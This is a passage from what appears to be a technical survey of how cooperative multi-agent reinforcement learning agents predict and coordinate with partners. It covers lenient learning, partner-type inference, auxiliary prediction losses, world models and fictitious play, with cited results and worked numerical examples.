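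- **Lenient learning** ignores most low rewards at first and takes more of them into account later. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, reason that a partner's early choices are mostly ones it will soon abandon, while its later choices show what it will actually do.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, describe a later lenient algorithm. Each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% whenever the agent uses that action. A reward below the current estimate lowers that estimate with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where θ controls how long lenience lasts. If θ is 1, about 2% of low rewards do so at the start, and 63% do so after about 780 uses of the action.

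Optimism can mislead agents when rewards are noisy. In one variant of the climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best reward for each action will value b at 14 and prefer it to a, which it values at 11. In a second variant, every joint action has a random reward with the same average as in the original game.

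Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on each game. The number of runs that ended at a best joint action was:

| Game | Ordinary independent learning | Optimistic | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (−10) | 9,997 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Climbing | 1,661 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Climbing, (b, b) noisy | 1,820 | 2,821 | 7,454 | 9,930 |
| Climbing, all rewards noisy | 1,763 | 3,874 | 2,558 | 9,016 |

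The climbing game shows the differences between the methods much better than the penalty game, which ordinary learners nearly always solved. Matignon and colleagues got similar results. Their ordinary learners succeeded in 97% of penalty game runs, even with a penalty of −100, but in only 16% of climbing game runs. They also show that changing a single exploration setting can make successful learners fail at the penalty game, which may be why Claus and Boutilier's agents did worse at it.

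Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game, and lenient learning was slower than the others. The table shows that agents can find the best joint action without modeling their partner, as long as they treat bad rewards the right way. Wei and Luke compared only independent learners, so we can't tell how a joint-action learner would have done.

The benefit of leniency depends on the partner also overlooking low rewards. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient agent with an ordinary independent learner in the climbing game, the number of successful runs fell from 9,999 to 27. With an optimistic partner, 9,933 runs succeeded. They hadn't retuned the partners for these tests, but the gap seems too wide for that to explain all of it. A lenient agent can overlook the −30 penalties, but an ordinary partner still learns from them to avoid action a.

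*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) examines the other half of Claus and Boutilier's explanation, that joint-action learners waste what they know by averaging. In the experiment, two predators chased two prey on a grid. In one condition, the predators learned values for joint actions, and each then averaged those values over its partner's actions as if all were equally likely. They took up to 18 steps longer than independent learners to make two captures. In another condition, both predators took the joint action with the highest value. On a 5×5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the time from 40.8 steps to 23.7.

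On an 8×8 grid, the same change made the predators 6–15% slower. The pair had to learn about 25 joint actions in each situation, compared with five individual ones, and on the larger grid it had usually never tried the joint action it rated highest. Knowing the value of joint actions seems to help only after enough experience with them. The experiment isn't a clean test of shared reward, because the predators compete with the prey, the independent learners each had their own reward, and one predator can catch prey alone.

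### Independent learners on larger benchmarks

Ignoring the partner may not be such a handicap, since independent learners have often done reasonably well on harder tasks. In 2020, De Witt and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether independent learning was all one needed for a set of cooperative battles in the video game StarCraft. They used independent proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a common learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change an agent's policy. *Coordination Matters* (2026) describes the independent version as training each agent separately, without a shared critic. It is usually compared with multi-agent PPO, which adds a critic with centralised information during training. Neither method includes an explicit partner model.

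Centralised and independent training perform similarly. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) describes a consensus that centralised training brings "modest but reliable gains" on purely cooperative benchmarks. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, is a partial exception. Both methods do well in most of its scenarios, but independent PPO does better in three. *TABX* cites earlier findings that a centralised critic can generalise poorly or give misleading values.

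Recent work suggests that many of the benchmarks don't require agents to work out what their partners will do, so these scores may not be strong evidence against the need for prediction.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a game in which each of four agents picks an action and guesses what the others will pick. The agents share a reward that depends only on correct guesses. Agents trained with independent PPO scored 9.97 if they had a memory and could see their neighbours' previous actions. Agents that could see nothing, not even their own past actions, still scored about 9 because they had settled on a convention that let each guess the others' actions.

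When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with fixed ones, every type of agent dropped to between 4 and 5. They then trained new agents alongside partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, so that no convention could form in advance. Agents with memory learned to follow the cycle, those without it did worse, and the blind agents failed. The same learning algorithm can therefore produce real prediction when a convention isn't enough.

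In a follow-up, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 37 scenarios from existing benchmarks, using both kinds of PPO, with and without memory. Memory improved the score in only 16 scenarios, and in none of the Overcooked kitchens. An agent without memory can't use a long record of its partner's habits, so most of these tasks don't require one.

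The researchers also found that in all five of the original Overcooked kitchens, the agents' simultaneous actions were linked in ways that their current observations didn't explain, as one would expect if they had settled into fixed roles. One agent's past helped to predict the other's next action in only two of these kitchens, but it did in all 11 kitchens of a newer version of Overcooked that hides some information.

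These measurements describe what particular algorithms learned, and a better algorithm might use memory where these didn't. In Hanabi, for example, memory brought no significant gain, but Tessera and colleagues attribute this to both PPO methods failing to use it well. The good scores of independent learners show that agents trained together can often manage with a convention, but they provide little evidence about tasks where a convention isn't enough.

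### When the partner's help is invisible

A joint-action learner needs to see what its partner did, even if only afterwards. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), studied a task in which the partner's most helpful act stays hidden. Two agents in a small grid world each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns a further 1 when both doors are open. For both doors to open, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and one that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a "hidden gift".

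Agents trained with each of nine learning methods, including independent and multi-agent PPO, ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Some learned to open their own door and kept the key, and others stopped earning even the individual reward. In a further test of four methods, it didn't help to tell the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key.

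The researchers then gave each agent its own last action as an extra input. Agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward without PPO's limit on updates, learned to open both doors far more often than chance. The PPO-based agents still failed, and Malenfant and Richards haven't fully explained why. The new input contained no information about the partner, but it let an agent connect the moment it dropped the key with the later reward.

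Success still varied a good deal, partly because the value of dropping the key depends on whether the partner has learned to use it. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by adding a correction for the partner's learning. The steadiest version used only the agent's own policy to calculate the correction, and was more reliable than an established method that uses the partner's actual policy.

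The task differs from a pure common-reward game because each agent also has an individual reward. This reward gives the agent a reason to learn to use the key. An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after use, so the two rewards don't conflict at that point. When Malenfant and Richards removed either reward, the agents succeeded less often.

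## How can an agent learn to predict its partner?

The joint-action learners of Claus and Boutilier predicted their partner's next choice by counting its past choices, without considering the situation. Suppose a cook fetches an onion whenever the pot has room and a plate whenever the pot is full, and the pot is full half the time. An agent that only counts past choices would give each option a 50% chance, while an agent that looked at the pot could predict every choice.

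Depending on the method, taking the situation into account requires a list of ways the partner might behave, a record of what the partner saw and did during training, or a partner much like the agent itself.

### Weighing up a short list of partner types

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses agents that start with a list of possible types for their partner. A type is a rule that gives the probability of every action after any history. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to study games in which players lack information about one another.

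The agent gives each type a starting probability, called a prior. Whenever the partner acts, the agent multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have acted that way, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(type | history) ∝ P(type) × π(first action | type) × π(second action | type) × …

In the L, M and R example, agent 1 should do the shared job M unless it thinks the probability that its partner will do M is above 0.6. Suppose the list has two types of partner, an eager one that does M 90% of the time and a reluctant one that does it 20% of the time, and agent 1 starts out thinking both are equally likely.

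| Agent 1 has seen | Probability that partner is eager | Predicted chance of M | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.55 | M |
| M | 0.82 | 0.77 | L |
| M, then R | 0.36 | 0.45 | M |

For the second row, agent 1 multiplies 0.5 by 0.9 for the eager type and 0.5 by 0.2 for the reluctant one, which gives 0.45 and 0.10. It then divides 0.45 by their sum, 0.55, to get a probability of 0.82 that its partner is eager. One observation is enough to change agent 1's action because the list excludes nearly everything else the partner could be doing.

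The agent needs no training, but someone has to write the types or extract them from earlier data, and the agent has to see its partner's actions during the game. The agent then chooses the best response to its beliefs about its partner's type. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) combines these beliefs with planning over future steps in a method called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination.

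If the list includes the partner's true type, the agent's predictions become accurate. Albrecht and colleagues show that a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer carries over to their setting, so the predictions come arbitrarily close to the partner's true behaviour, provided that the agent never gives zero probability to something that can happen. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) assumes that the true type is on the list.

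An agent can become confident in the wrong type if its list omits the partner's actual type. Suppose the partner in the example alternates between M and R. A reluctant partner would make each such pair of choices with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and an eager partner with probability only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After ten rounds, agent 1 is 95% sure that its partner is reluctant. From then on it always does M and earns 12 on average, whereas an agent with "alternates" on its list would earn 14.

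Albrecht and colleagues found that an agent can sometimes complete its task optimally with wrong types, if those types lead to matching situations with the same probabilities as the true types. They also designed a statistical test for checking during play whether a type fits. In their experiments, the choice of prior had a lasting effect on payoffs, and the size of the effect depended on how far ahead the agent planned. Their model gives each player its own payoff, so these results don't directly show how much a shared reward would increase if the agent's beliefs were better.

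Multiplying all the probabilities together also assumes that the partner never changes type. If agent 1 has seen its partner do R 20 times in a row, it would have to see M 28 times in a row before switching to L. If it allows a 10% chance that the partner changes type before each round, two Ms are enough. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses this idea in a language-model agent that tracks the probability that its teammate is using each skill, allows for a change of skill, and bases each update on a limited window of recent actions.

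Another recent method, *RecBayes* (2025), works without seeing the partner's actions. It trains a classifier with memory on what the agent itself observed while working with earlier teams. The classifier then identifies which team and task the agent has joined, though it still chooses from a list of known teams. The method worked in environments with up to nearly a million states, and the agent also helped the teams with their tasks.

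### An extra output that predicts the next action

When nobody can list the partner's possible types, a neural network can learn to predict the partner from experience. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started with a standard learning agent whose network outputs a policy and an estimate of future reward. They added an output that gives a probability for each action the agent's teammate might take.

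During training, the learning procedure compares these probabilities with what the teammate actually did. The error measure is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the steps of a game:

prediction loss = −average of log p(action the teammate took)

The loss for a step is 0.22 if the network gave the teammate's action a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gave that action a probability of only 0.2. The procedure adds this loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual reinforcement-learning loss and adjusts the network to reduce the total. Training requires the teammate's actions, but afterwards the network uses only the agent's observations.

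Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tried two ways of connecting the prediction to the choice of action. In the first, the policy and the prediction share the earlier layers of the network, so learning to predict changes the features that the policy relies on, but the policy doesn't take the prediction as an input. In the second, part of the network specialises in the teammate, and its features feed into the policy and the reward estimate.

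They tested both designs on a cooperative task in which two agents must stand on either side of an object and carry it to a goal. The object moves only if both agents choose the same direction at once. One teammate was "hesitant" and moved partly at random, and the other was "stubborn" and preferred a fixed path. All the agents did about equally well for the first 30,000 episodes. After that, the predicting agents earned more reward than the same agent without the extra output. The first design's lead became statistically significant after about 60,000 episodes with the hesitant teammate and 90,000 with the stubborn one.

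Prediction therefore came with a higher joint reward here, though the teammates were fixed programs that didn't learn. The comparison also doesn't show whether the gain came from knowledge of the teammate or from the general benefit of an extra training signal. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which uses similar outputs to predict teammates' movements and rewards, gives both as reasons for the method, because reward alone gives a network little direct feedback on how well it represents its surroundings, and a network that learns only from reward may drop information about teammates.

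Predicting a partner's actions better than chance doesn't always raise the reward. In the coin game of Raileanu and colleagues, two agents pick up coins on a grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent privately receives a colour, and both get the same reward. The number of coins collected in each colour is squared, and the reward is the sum of the squares for the two agents' colours minus the square for the third colour. Taking all 12 coins gives 16 + 16 − 16 = 16, while taking only the eight coins in the agents' colours gives 32.

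Raileanu and colleagues trained one agent with an extra prediction output and another with a separate prediction network that fed into its policy. Both agents predicted their partner's next action correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five actions. But they collected coins of the partner's colour no more often than coins of the penalised colour, just like an agent with no partner model. Their prediction training rewarded only predicting the partner's next action, such as a step left, but they needed to know the partner's colour to choose which coins to collect.

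Where predictions do help, they may speed up learning without improving the final result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models* (Höpner, 2020) re-examined a method by Andrea Tacchetti and colleagues that adds predictions of teammates' actions to the input of an agent's policy. The agents needed fewer steps of experience to reach a given reward but ended up no better than agents without predictions. Höpner reproduced the reduction in steps in one of the environments. He also found that the prediction network took as much computing time as the policy, so an agent without it reached the same reward up to ten hours sooner.

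A variant needs no labels for the partner's actions. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent predicts the next state of the world, which it can do well only if it anticipates what the other agents in view will do. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) tested this kind of prediction loss in a larger environment. The agents learned to predict roughly where other players would move, but in almost every case they performed worse than agents trained without the loss.

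True information about a teammate can help an agent in some settings and hurt it in others. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that adapt by reading the history of play, without further changes to their networks. Giving them the teammate's true actions raised the average return from 8.10 to 9.01 with new teammates, but lowered it from 2.57 to −0.45 in new layouts.

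The most encouraging recent results come from pairs of language-model agents. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, trained pairs on six tasks with a joint reward. They gave each agent a small network with memory that summarises the game so far and passes the summary to the language model. During training, this network also learned to predict the partner's next action, hidden facts about the task, or both. These were the percentage scores:

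| Task | No summary network | Predicting the partner | Predicting the task | Predicting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource gathering | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Bridge building | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Cross-lingual search | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Multi-source search | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Phone assistant | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| File system | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

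Bridge building was the only task in which partner prediction helped more than task prediction. The agents there start on opposite sides of a gap and must divide the same kind of work. In the file-system task, one agent can only read files and the other can only change them. Partner prediction was still accompanied by a gain of 5.7 points, as we would expect if its usefulness doesn't depend on overlap between the agents' work.

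These gains may overstate the value of prediction. The system in the first column has no summary network, so the results in the second column also include whatever that network contributes without any predictions. Most of the differences between the first two columns are smaller than the variation between runs, and the bridge-building test used only three maps. Adding partner prediction to task prediction gives a cleaner comparison, since both systems have the summary network. The improvement ranges from 1.6 to 9.6 points.

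Some work reports how well an agent predicts as a separate measure. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) takes an Overcooked agent's predicted next state and works out the partner's predicted move from the change in position. This tests whether the agent has some model of its partner, but not whether the model raises the score.

### Inferring a compact code from the agent's own observations

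An agent in another room can't see what its partner is doing, so it has to work from indirect signs. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM) for this case. It has two parts:

- **An encoder** with memory reads the agent's own observations and past actions. At each step it produces a short list of numbers, z, which serves as a code for the partner.
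- **A decoder** tries to reconstruct from z what the partner is observing and doing at that step.

The training loss is the squared error in reconstructing the partner's observation plus the cross-entropy loss for predicting the partner's action, so training requires a record of what the partner saw and did. After training, the agent discards the decoder and needs only its own information. The policy receives the code z and the current observation, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to act differently for different codes.

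Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in a cooperative, a mixed and a competitive environment, each with ten fixed partner or opponent policies. In the cooperative environment, two agents must each go to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send messages of five numbers, whose meaning the learning agent has to work out. The shared reward rises as both agents get closer to their landmarks.

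LIAM got higher returns than an agent with memory but no partner model. In all three environments, its returns were closer to those of an agent that could see the partner's observations and actions during play than to the memory-only agent's. In the cooperative environment, better prediction accompanied higher joint reward, and after ten steps LIAM identified both the partner's action and its own colour more than 90% of the time.

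In one episode, the agent was red but could not see its own colour. By step 7 it was moving towards the blue landmark because it had wrongly inferred that it was blue. It kept sending different messages and watching how the partner moved in response. After step 10 it revised its inference and turned towards the correct landmark.

In this task, the partner's observation was at least as important as its action because the observation included the agent's own colour. Returns fell substantially when Papoudakis and colleagues trained the decoder to reconstruct only the actions or only the observations. They fell furthest when the decoder predicted the agent's own next observation and action, with no data from the partner. Another comparison used a network that predicts which of the ten policies the partner is following. It came close to LIAM in the cooperative environment, where the policies used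 clearly different messages, but did worse in the other two.

LIAM fails if the partner's actions don't affect what the agent observes, because the code then describes only an average partner. The original method also assumes that partners don't learn. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) uses a version in which all agents learn at once, each with its own encoder and decoder. This version assumes that the agents are alike.

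*Before We Act* (2026) extends the idea from inferring what a partner is doing to predicting how it will respond. Each robot infers a code from its own history and uses it to estimate how teammates would react to several movements it could make, including waiting and slowing down. As with LIAM, the team's data is available only during training. A partner that is choosing at the same moment can't react to a movement it hasn't seen, so these estimates are about later steps.

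### Using one's own policy as the model

Raileanu and colleagues had the agent use its own policy network to model its partner, instead of learning a separate partner model. The network takes three inputs: the state, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the partner's goal. To infer the partner's goal, the agent runs the network from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its estimate until the network gives a higher probability to the action the partner actually took. The agent uses the improved estimate when it next chooses an action.

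The agent has to see the whole grid and its partner's actions, during training and when it is used after training. It never needs to be told the partner's goal. The agents take turns in the coin game, so each sees its partner's latest move before making its own.

This method succeeded in the coin game, where predicting actions had brought no gain. The agents collected clearly more coins of the partner's colour than of the penalised colour. They earned more than all the agents without goal inference, but less than agents that knew the partner's colour. They began to tell the two colours apart at about the point in training when they were inferring the right colour in 75% of games. Raising the number of adjustments to the inference per step from one to five improved performance by 6.9%, but going from ten to 20 added less than 0.45%.

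The gain was smaller in the door game, where one agent has to hold open the right door for the other. Agents took longer to work out their partner's goal in this game, so they had fewer steps left to act on it.

The method depends on overlapping action spaces because an agent can only interpret an action that its own policy could have produced. In Szlatincsán and colleagues' household setting, the robot can't wash a cup. If the human washed one, the robot's policy couldn't assign that action a probability, so the action couldn't count for or against any goal. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that the method treats the agents as identical, which suits agents with similar abilities and a fixed set of shared goals. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) define equal abilities precisely, as meaning that any two agents would have the same legal actions if they were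 in the same place with the same knowledge.

Agents with the same list of actions can still misread each other. Suppose a soup is ready, and the partner will either serve it or fetch an onion. In the partner's position, the agent would turn right 80% of the time if it wanted an onion, but only 10% of the time if it meant to serve, because the quickest way to the plates is through a gap on the left. If the agent initially thinks both goals are equally likely and then sees the partner turn right, it becomes 89% sure that the partner wants an onion, and goes to serve the soup itself.

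But the partner is too wide for the gap, so it turns right 90% of the time when it means to serve. Had the agent used that figure, it would have put the chance that the partner meant to serve at 53% and learned almost nothing from the turn. By relying on its own policy, the agent mistook weak evidence for strong evidence, and now both may go for the soup. The agent makes a similar mistake when its partner has an unfamiliar goal, because it picks whichever of its own possible goals best fits the partner's behavior.

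An agent can avoid this by learning from feedback what its partner's movements mean. In *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a maze game in which two players take turns moving one token, but each player has different walls. The player who needs help makes detours that signal which move it wants. During training, the helper proposes moves, learns whether they were the intended ones, and builds a simple pattern-recogniser for each of its four moves. The success rate with this method came within 4–7% of what the pair achieved by talking directly.

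### Imagining the partner inside a world model

A world model is a network that learns to simulate an agent's environment, so that the agent can practise on imagined experience. In most such models the partner is just another part of the environment. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes to give it a part of its own. The design builds on Dreamer, a world model for single agents, and splits the model's internal description of the current situation in two:

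- **The environment part** has to reconstruct what the agent observes.
- **The teammate part** has to predict the teammate's next action.

The part of the agent that models its teammate learns to predict the teammate's observed actions using a cross-entropy loss, plus a penalty that keeps its description of the teammate from changing erratically between steps. Both in training and in use, the agent would rely on observed actions, without access to the teammate's observations or policy. The agent's policy and its estimate of future reward both take the description as input. While practising, the agent could also sample different descriptions to imagine different teammates.

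The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments, so nobody knows yet whether the split raises joint reward or even improves prediction. Leroy-Stone plans to test it mainly in Overcooked, and also in simple movement tasks and Melting Pot, a collection of social environments. The tests would measure reward, the amount of experience needed, and performance with new partners, using existing toolkits that standardise environments and baselines. The split may be incomplete, because the agent usually observes its teammate, so the environment part has to describe the teammate as well.

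Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025) tested a similar system in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a world model with a separate teammate predictor. The predictor takes the agent's own compressed observations as input and learns from the teammates' true actions, which it needs only in training. The policy receives the predicted probabilities directly. Because teammates act erratically early in training, Deihim and colleagues stop the prediction loss from changing the network that compresses observations. Any benefit from the predictor must therefore come from giving its predictions to the policy, whereas in the first design of Hernandez-Leal and colleagues it could only come from better shared features.

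With little training experience, the system won an average of 61.1% of battles across 12 StarCraft scenarios, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier world model and 24.3% for the best method without a world model. Deihim and colleagues then removed the teammate predictor and tested the system again on seven tasks, measuring the percentage of battles won in StarCraft and the reward in the other tasks.

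| Task | With predictor | Without predictor |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 83.0 | 65.0 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| StarCraft, many banelings | 74.0 | 0.0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| Pistonball | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 146.8 | 130.0 |
| Pure Coordination | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The two drops to zero show that this system relies on its teammate predictor, perhaps because each agent practises alone in its own imagined world and has no other source of information about what its teammates will do. The scenario itself doesn't require such a predictor, since QMIX, an established method with no explicit partner model, won 60% of battles with eight marines after the same amount of experience.

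The predictor made no meaningful difference in Cooperative Pong, where two players keep a ball in play. Deihim and colleagues suggest that a player mainly has to follow the ball, and that the partner's movements may only be a distraction. The results vary a lot between runs, so the small differences in the table mean little.

In *MA-JEPA* (2026), agents don't have to guess their partner's action during imagined practice, because they all choose their actions in the same imagined situation and a joint model predicts the result of their combined actions. In actual use, each agent relies on its own observations. Deihim and colleagues had decided against a shared imagined world partly because agents might come to depend on information they wouldn't have in use.

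Their choice means the imagined teammates may be out of date. The system's performance sometimes dipped during training before recovering, and Deihim and colleagues suspect that the world model was falling behind the agents' rapidly changing policies. To limit the problem, they train the world model mainly on recent experience. When they used old and new experience equally, the win rate with eight marines fell from 65% to 52%.

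## What happens when both agents adjust to each other at once?

With most of the prediction methods above, an agent learned about a partner with fixed habits. When both agents predict, each bases its forecast on behaviour that the other is changing. Economists often study this with fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, an agent picks the best response to the frequencies of its partner's past choices. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners do much the same, but they also explore and have to learn the rewards.

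*Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) points out that Brown's method began as a way to compute equilibria and is odd as a model of learning. Each player assumes that its partner follows a fixed strategy, although the partner is adjusting in the same way.

### Two agents that always make the same choice

In the L, M and R example, the pair earns 14 if exactly one agent does M, 10 if both do and 8 if neither does. So each agent should do M if it thinks the probability of its partner doing M is below 0.6. Suppose each agent starts as if it had already seen its partner do M once and the other job 1.1 times.

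| Round | Belief that the partner will do M | Both agents choose | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ÷ 2.1 = 0.476 | M | 10 |
| 2 | 2 ÷ 3.1 = 0.645 | the other job | 8 |
| 3 | 2 ÷ 4.1 = 0.488 | M | 10 |
| 4 | 3 ÷ 5.1 = 0.588 | M | 10 |
| 5 | 4 ÷ 6.1 = 0.656 | the other job | 8 |

The same five choices then repeat forever, and the pair earns 9.2 on average. With coordination, it would earn 14. The agents would do better here if neither of them predicted anything. They would earn 11.6 if each independently chose M with probability 0.6, and 10 if both always chose M.

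The agents' beliefs nevertheless converge to 0.6. When the belief is above 0.6, both agents avoid M and the belief falls. When it is below 0.6, both do M and it rises. As the record grows, each new round changes the belief less, so these swings shrink. The value 0.6 is correct as a long-run average, since each agent does M in three rounds out of five.

Each agent mistakenly treats its partner's choice as independent of its own. Agent 1 expects that if it does M, its partner will do M 60% of the time, but the partner does so every time. Fudenberg and Kreps describe a similar game in which two players get zero round after round while their beliefs converge to an equilibrium. They doubt that real players would overlook such a striking pattern, but noticing it may not be enough. If only agent 1 learned the five-round pattern and responded to it, the pair would earn 14, but if both did so at the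 same moment, they would match again.

### What the convergence results guarantee

Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that fictitious play converges in every game where the players have identical payoffs, or payoffs that lead to the same best responses as identical payoffs would. Convergence here means that the frequencies of the players' past choices approach a Nash equilibrium or a set of them. The equilibrium may be mixed, meaning that the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. The theorem covers the L, M and R example, where the frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium in which each agent chooses M 60% of the time.

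The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents ever coordinate. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) describes this as learning only "in the weak sense", and adapts fictitious play so that the players' strategies in each round converge too. This stronger convergence still wouldn't guarantee a good result, because a pair that converged to the 60% mixture would earn 11.6.

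Convergence also doesn't ensure that agents find the best of several solutions. Fudenberg and Kreps note that if fictitious play ever reaches a strict equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching alone, it stays there. This includes poor equilibria such as (b, b) in the climbing game. The theorem doesn't guarantee fast convergence either. *Monte Carlo Fictitious Play for Finding Pure Nash Equilibria* states that ordinary fictitious play can need exponentially many rounds. It analyses a randomised version that, with probability one, finds a pure equilibrium (one in which no player randomises) in finite time.

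A common reward does rule out one kind of failure, in which even the frequencies of the agents' choices never settle. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, give examples of this failure in games without a common reward. In one, two people who aren't allowed to talk each choose a horse on a merry-go-round. Both would most like to ride side by side, but when they don't, their payoffs depend on who can see whom more easily. With the right starting history and an odd number of positions, at least seven, they chase each other round the circle forever, staying longer and longer at each place. Monderer and Shapley's theorem doesn't apply because the players' payoffs differ when they fail to coordinate.

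### Ways out of the cycle

The agents in the table keep matching because they have the same payoffs, record and rule. A large enough difference between them can end the cycle. Suppose agent 2 starts with a count of 1.4 for the other job instead of 1.1. In round 2, agent 1's belief is 0.645 and agent 2's is 0.588, so agent 1 does L while agent 2 does M. They earn 14, and each has seen its partner do what it expected, so they keep doing those jobs. But if agent 2 starts with 1.2, its belief stays on the same side of 0.6 as agent 1's, and the cycle never ends.

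A difference in the payoffs can have the same effect. If R were worth 3 instead of 4, agent 2 should do M whenever its belief is below 0.7. At a belief of 0.645, agent 1 would then switch to L and agent 2 would stay on M, so the pair would coordinate on the better of the two solutions from round 2 onward.

Agents can also break ties at random. If both start with counts of 1 and 1, their beliefs reach exactly 0.6 in round 4. Both jobs then look equally good, so each agent tosses a coin. Half the time they choose different jobs and coordinate from then on. As long as they keep matching, they reach another tie every five rounds, so the chance that they are still matching after four ties is 1 in 16.

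Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, prove that two fictitious players who break ties at random eventually coordinate in almost every game with two actions each. The exceptions are games like L, M and R, in which one player's position mirrors the other's. They also state that even these pairs coordinate if all payoffs and starting beliefs are rational numbers, but the run in the table is a counterexample. With starting counts of 1 and 1.1, the belief is never exactly 0.6, so the agents never have a tie to break.

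Inertia, which doesn't depend on ties, means that an agent sometimes repeats its last choice even when another looks better. In round 2 of the table, both agents want to leave M. If each has a 10% chance of staying, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them leaves, and after that neither wants to move. *Fictitious Play in Extensive-Form Games of Imperfect Information* (Castiglione and Arslan, 2025) combines inertia with fading memory, which gives recent rounds more weight, and proves that with a common payoff, the players' actual choices then settle with probability one on a course of play that they repeat forever. The result also covers games with several moves, in which players see only the moves that actually occur. The final course of play is an equilibrium but may not be the best one.

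Two agents can both forget old rounds and still fail to coordinate. If both remember only the previous round, they alternate between M and their other jobs and earn 9 on average. Sela and Herreiner show that for every memory length there are games in which two players with that memory may never coordinate. But a player with limited memory and one with unlimited memory eventually coordinate in every game where each has two actions. In the L, M and R example, if agent 1 keeps its full record and agent 2 remembers only the last round, they earn 10, 8 and 10 in the first three rounds and 14 in every round after that.

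*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) describes players who come from large groups and have incomplete information about the past. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) explains that each player in this model looks at a random sample of the most recent rounds and chooses the best response to it. Suppose both agents did M, then their other jobs, then M, and each now recalls one of those three rounds at random. An agent that recalls M will do its other job, and one that recalls the other job will do M. The chance that they choose differently from each other is 4 in 9. Once they have used the same solution in every round they can recall, any sample will lead them to choose it again, and they have a convention.

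Young also lets players make occasional mistakes, so no convention is permanent. As mistakes become rarer, the players spend nearly all their time on the convention that is hardest to upset. When each player has two actions, we can find this convention by multiplying together the amounts each player would lose by abandoning it alone. The convention with the larger product is the hardest to upset. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both hunt a hare, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing and its partner gets 3. A hunter who switches alone loses 1 if both were hunting stags and 2 if both were hunting hares. The products are therefore 1 for stags and 4 for hares, so the players mostly hunt hares.

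This can't happen in a game of that size when the players share a reward. If one player leaves either convention, the result is one of the same two mismatches, so each player loses more by leaving the convention with the higher reward. Mistakes therefore favour that convention, though Bokrantz notes that Young's rule doesn't extend to larger games.

### Rewarding agents for being predictable

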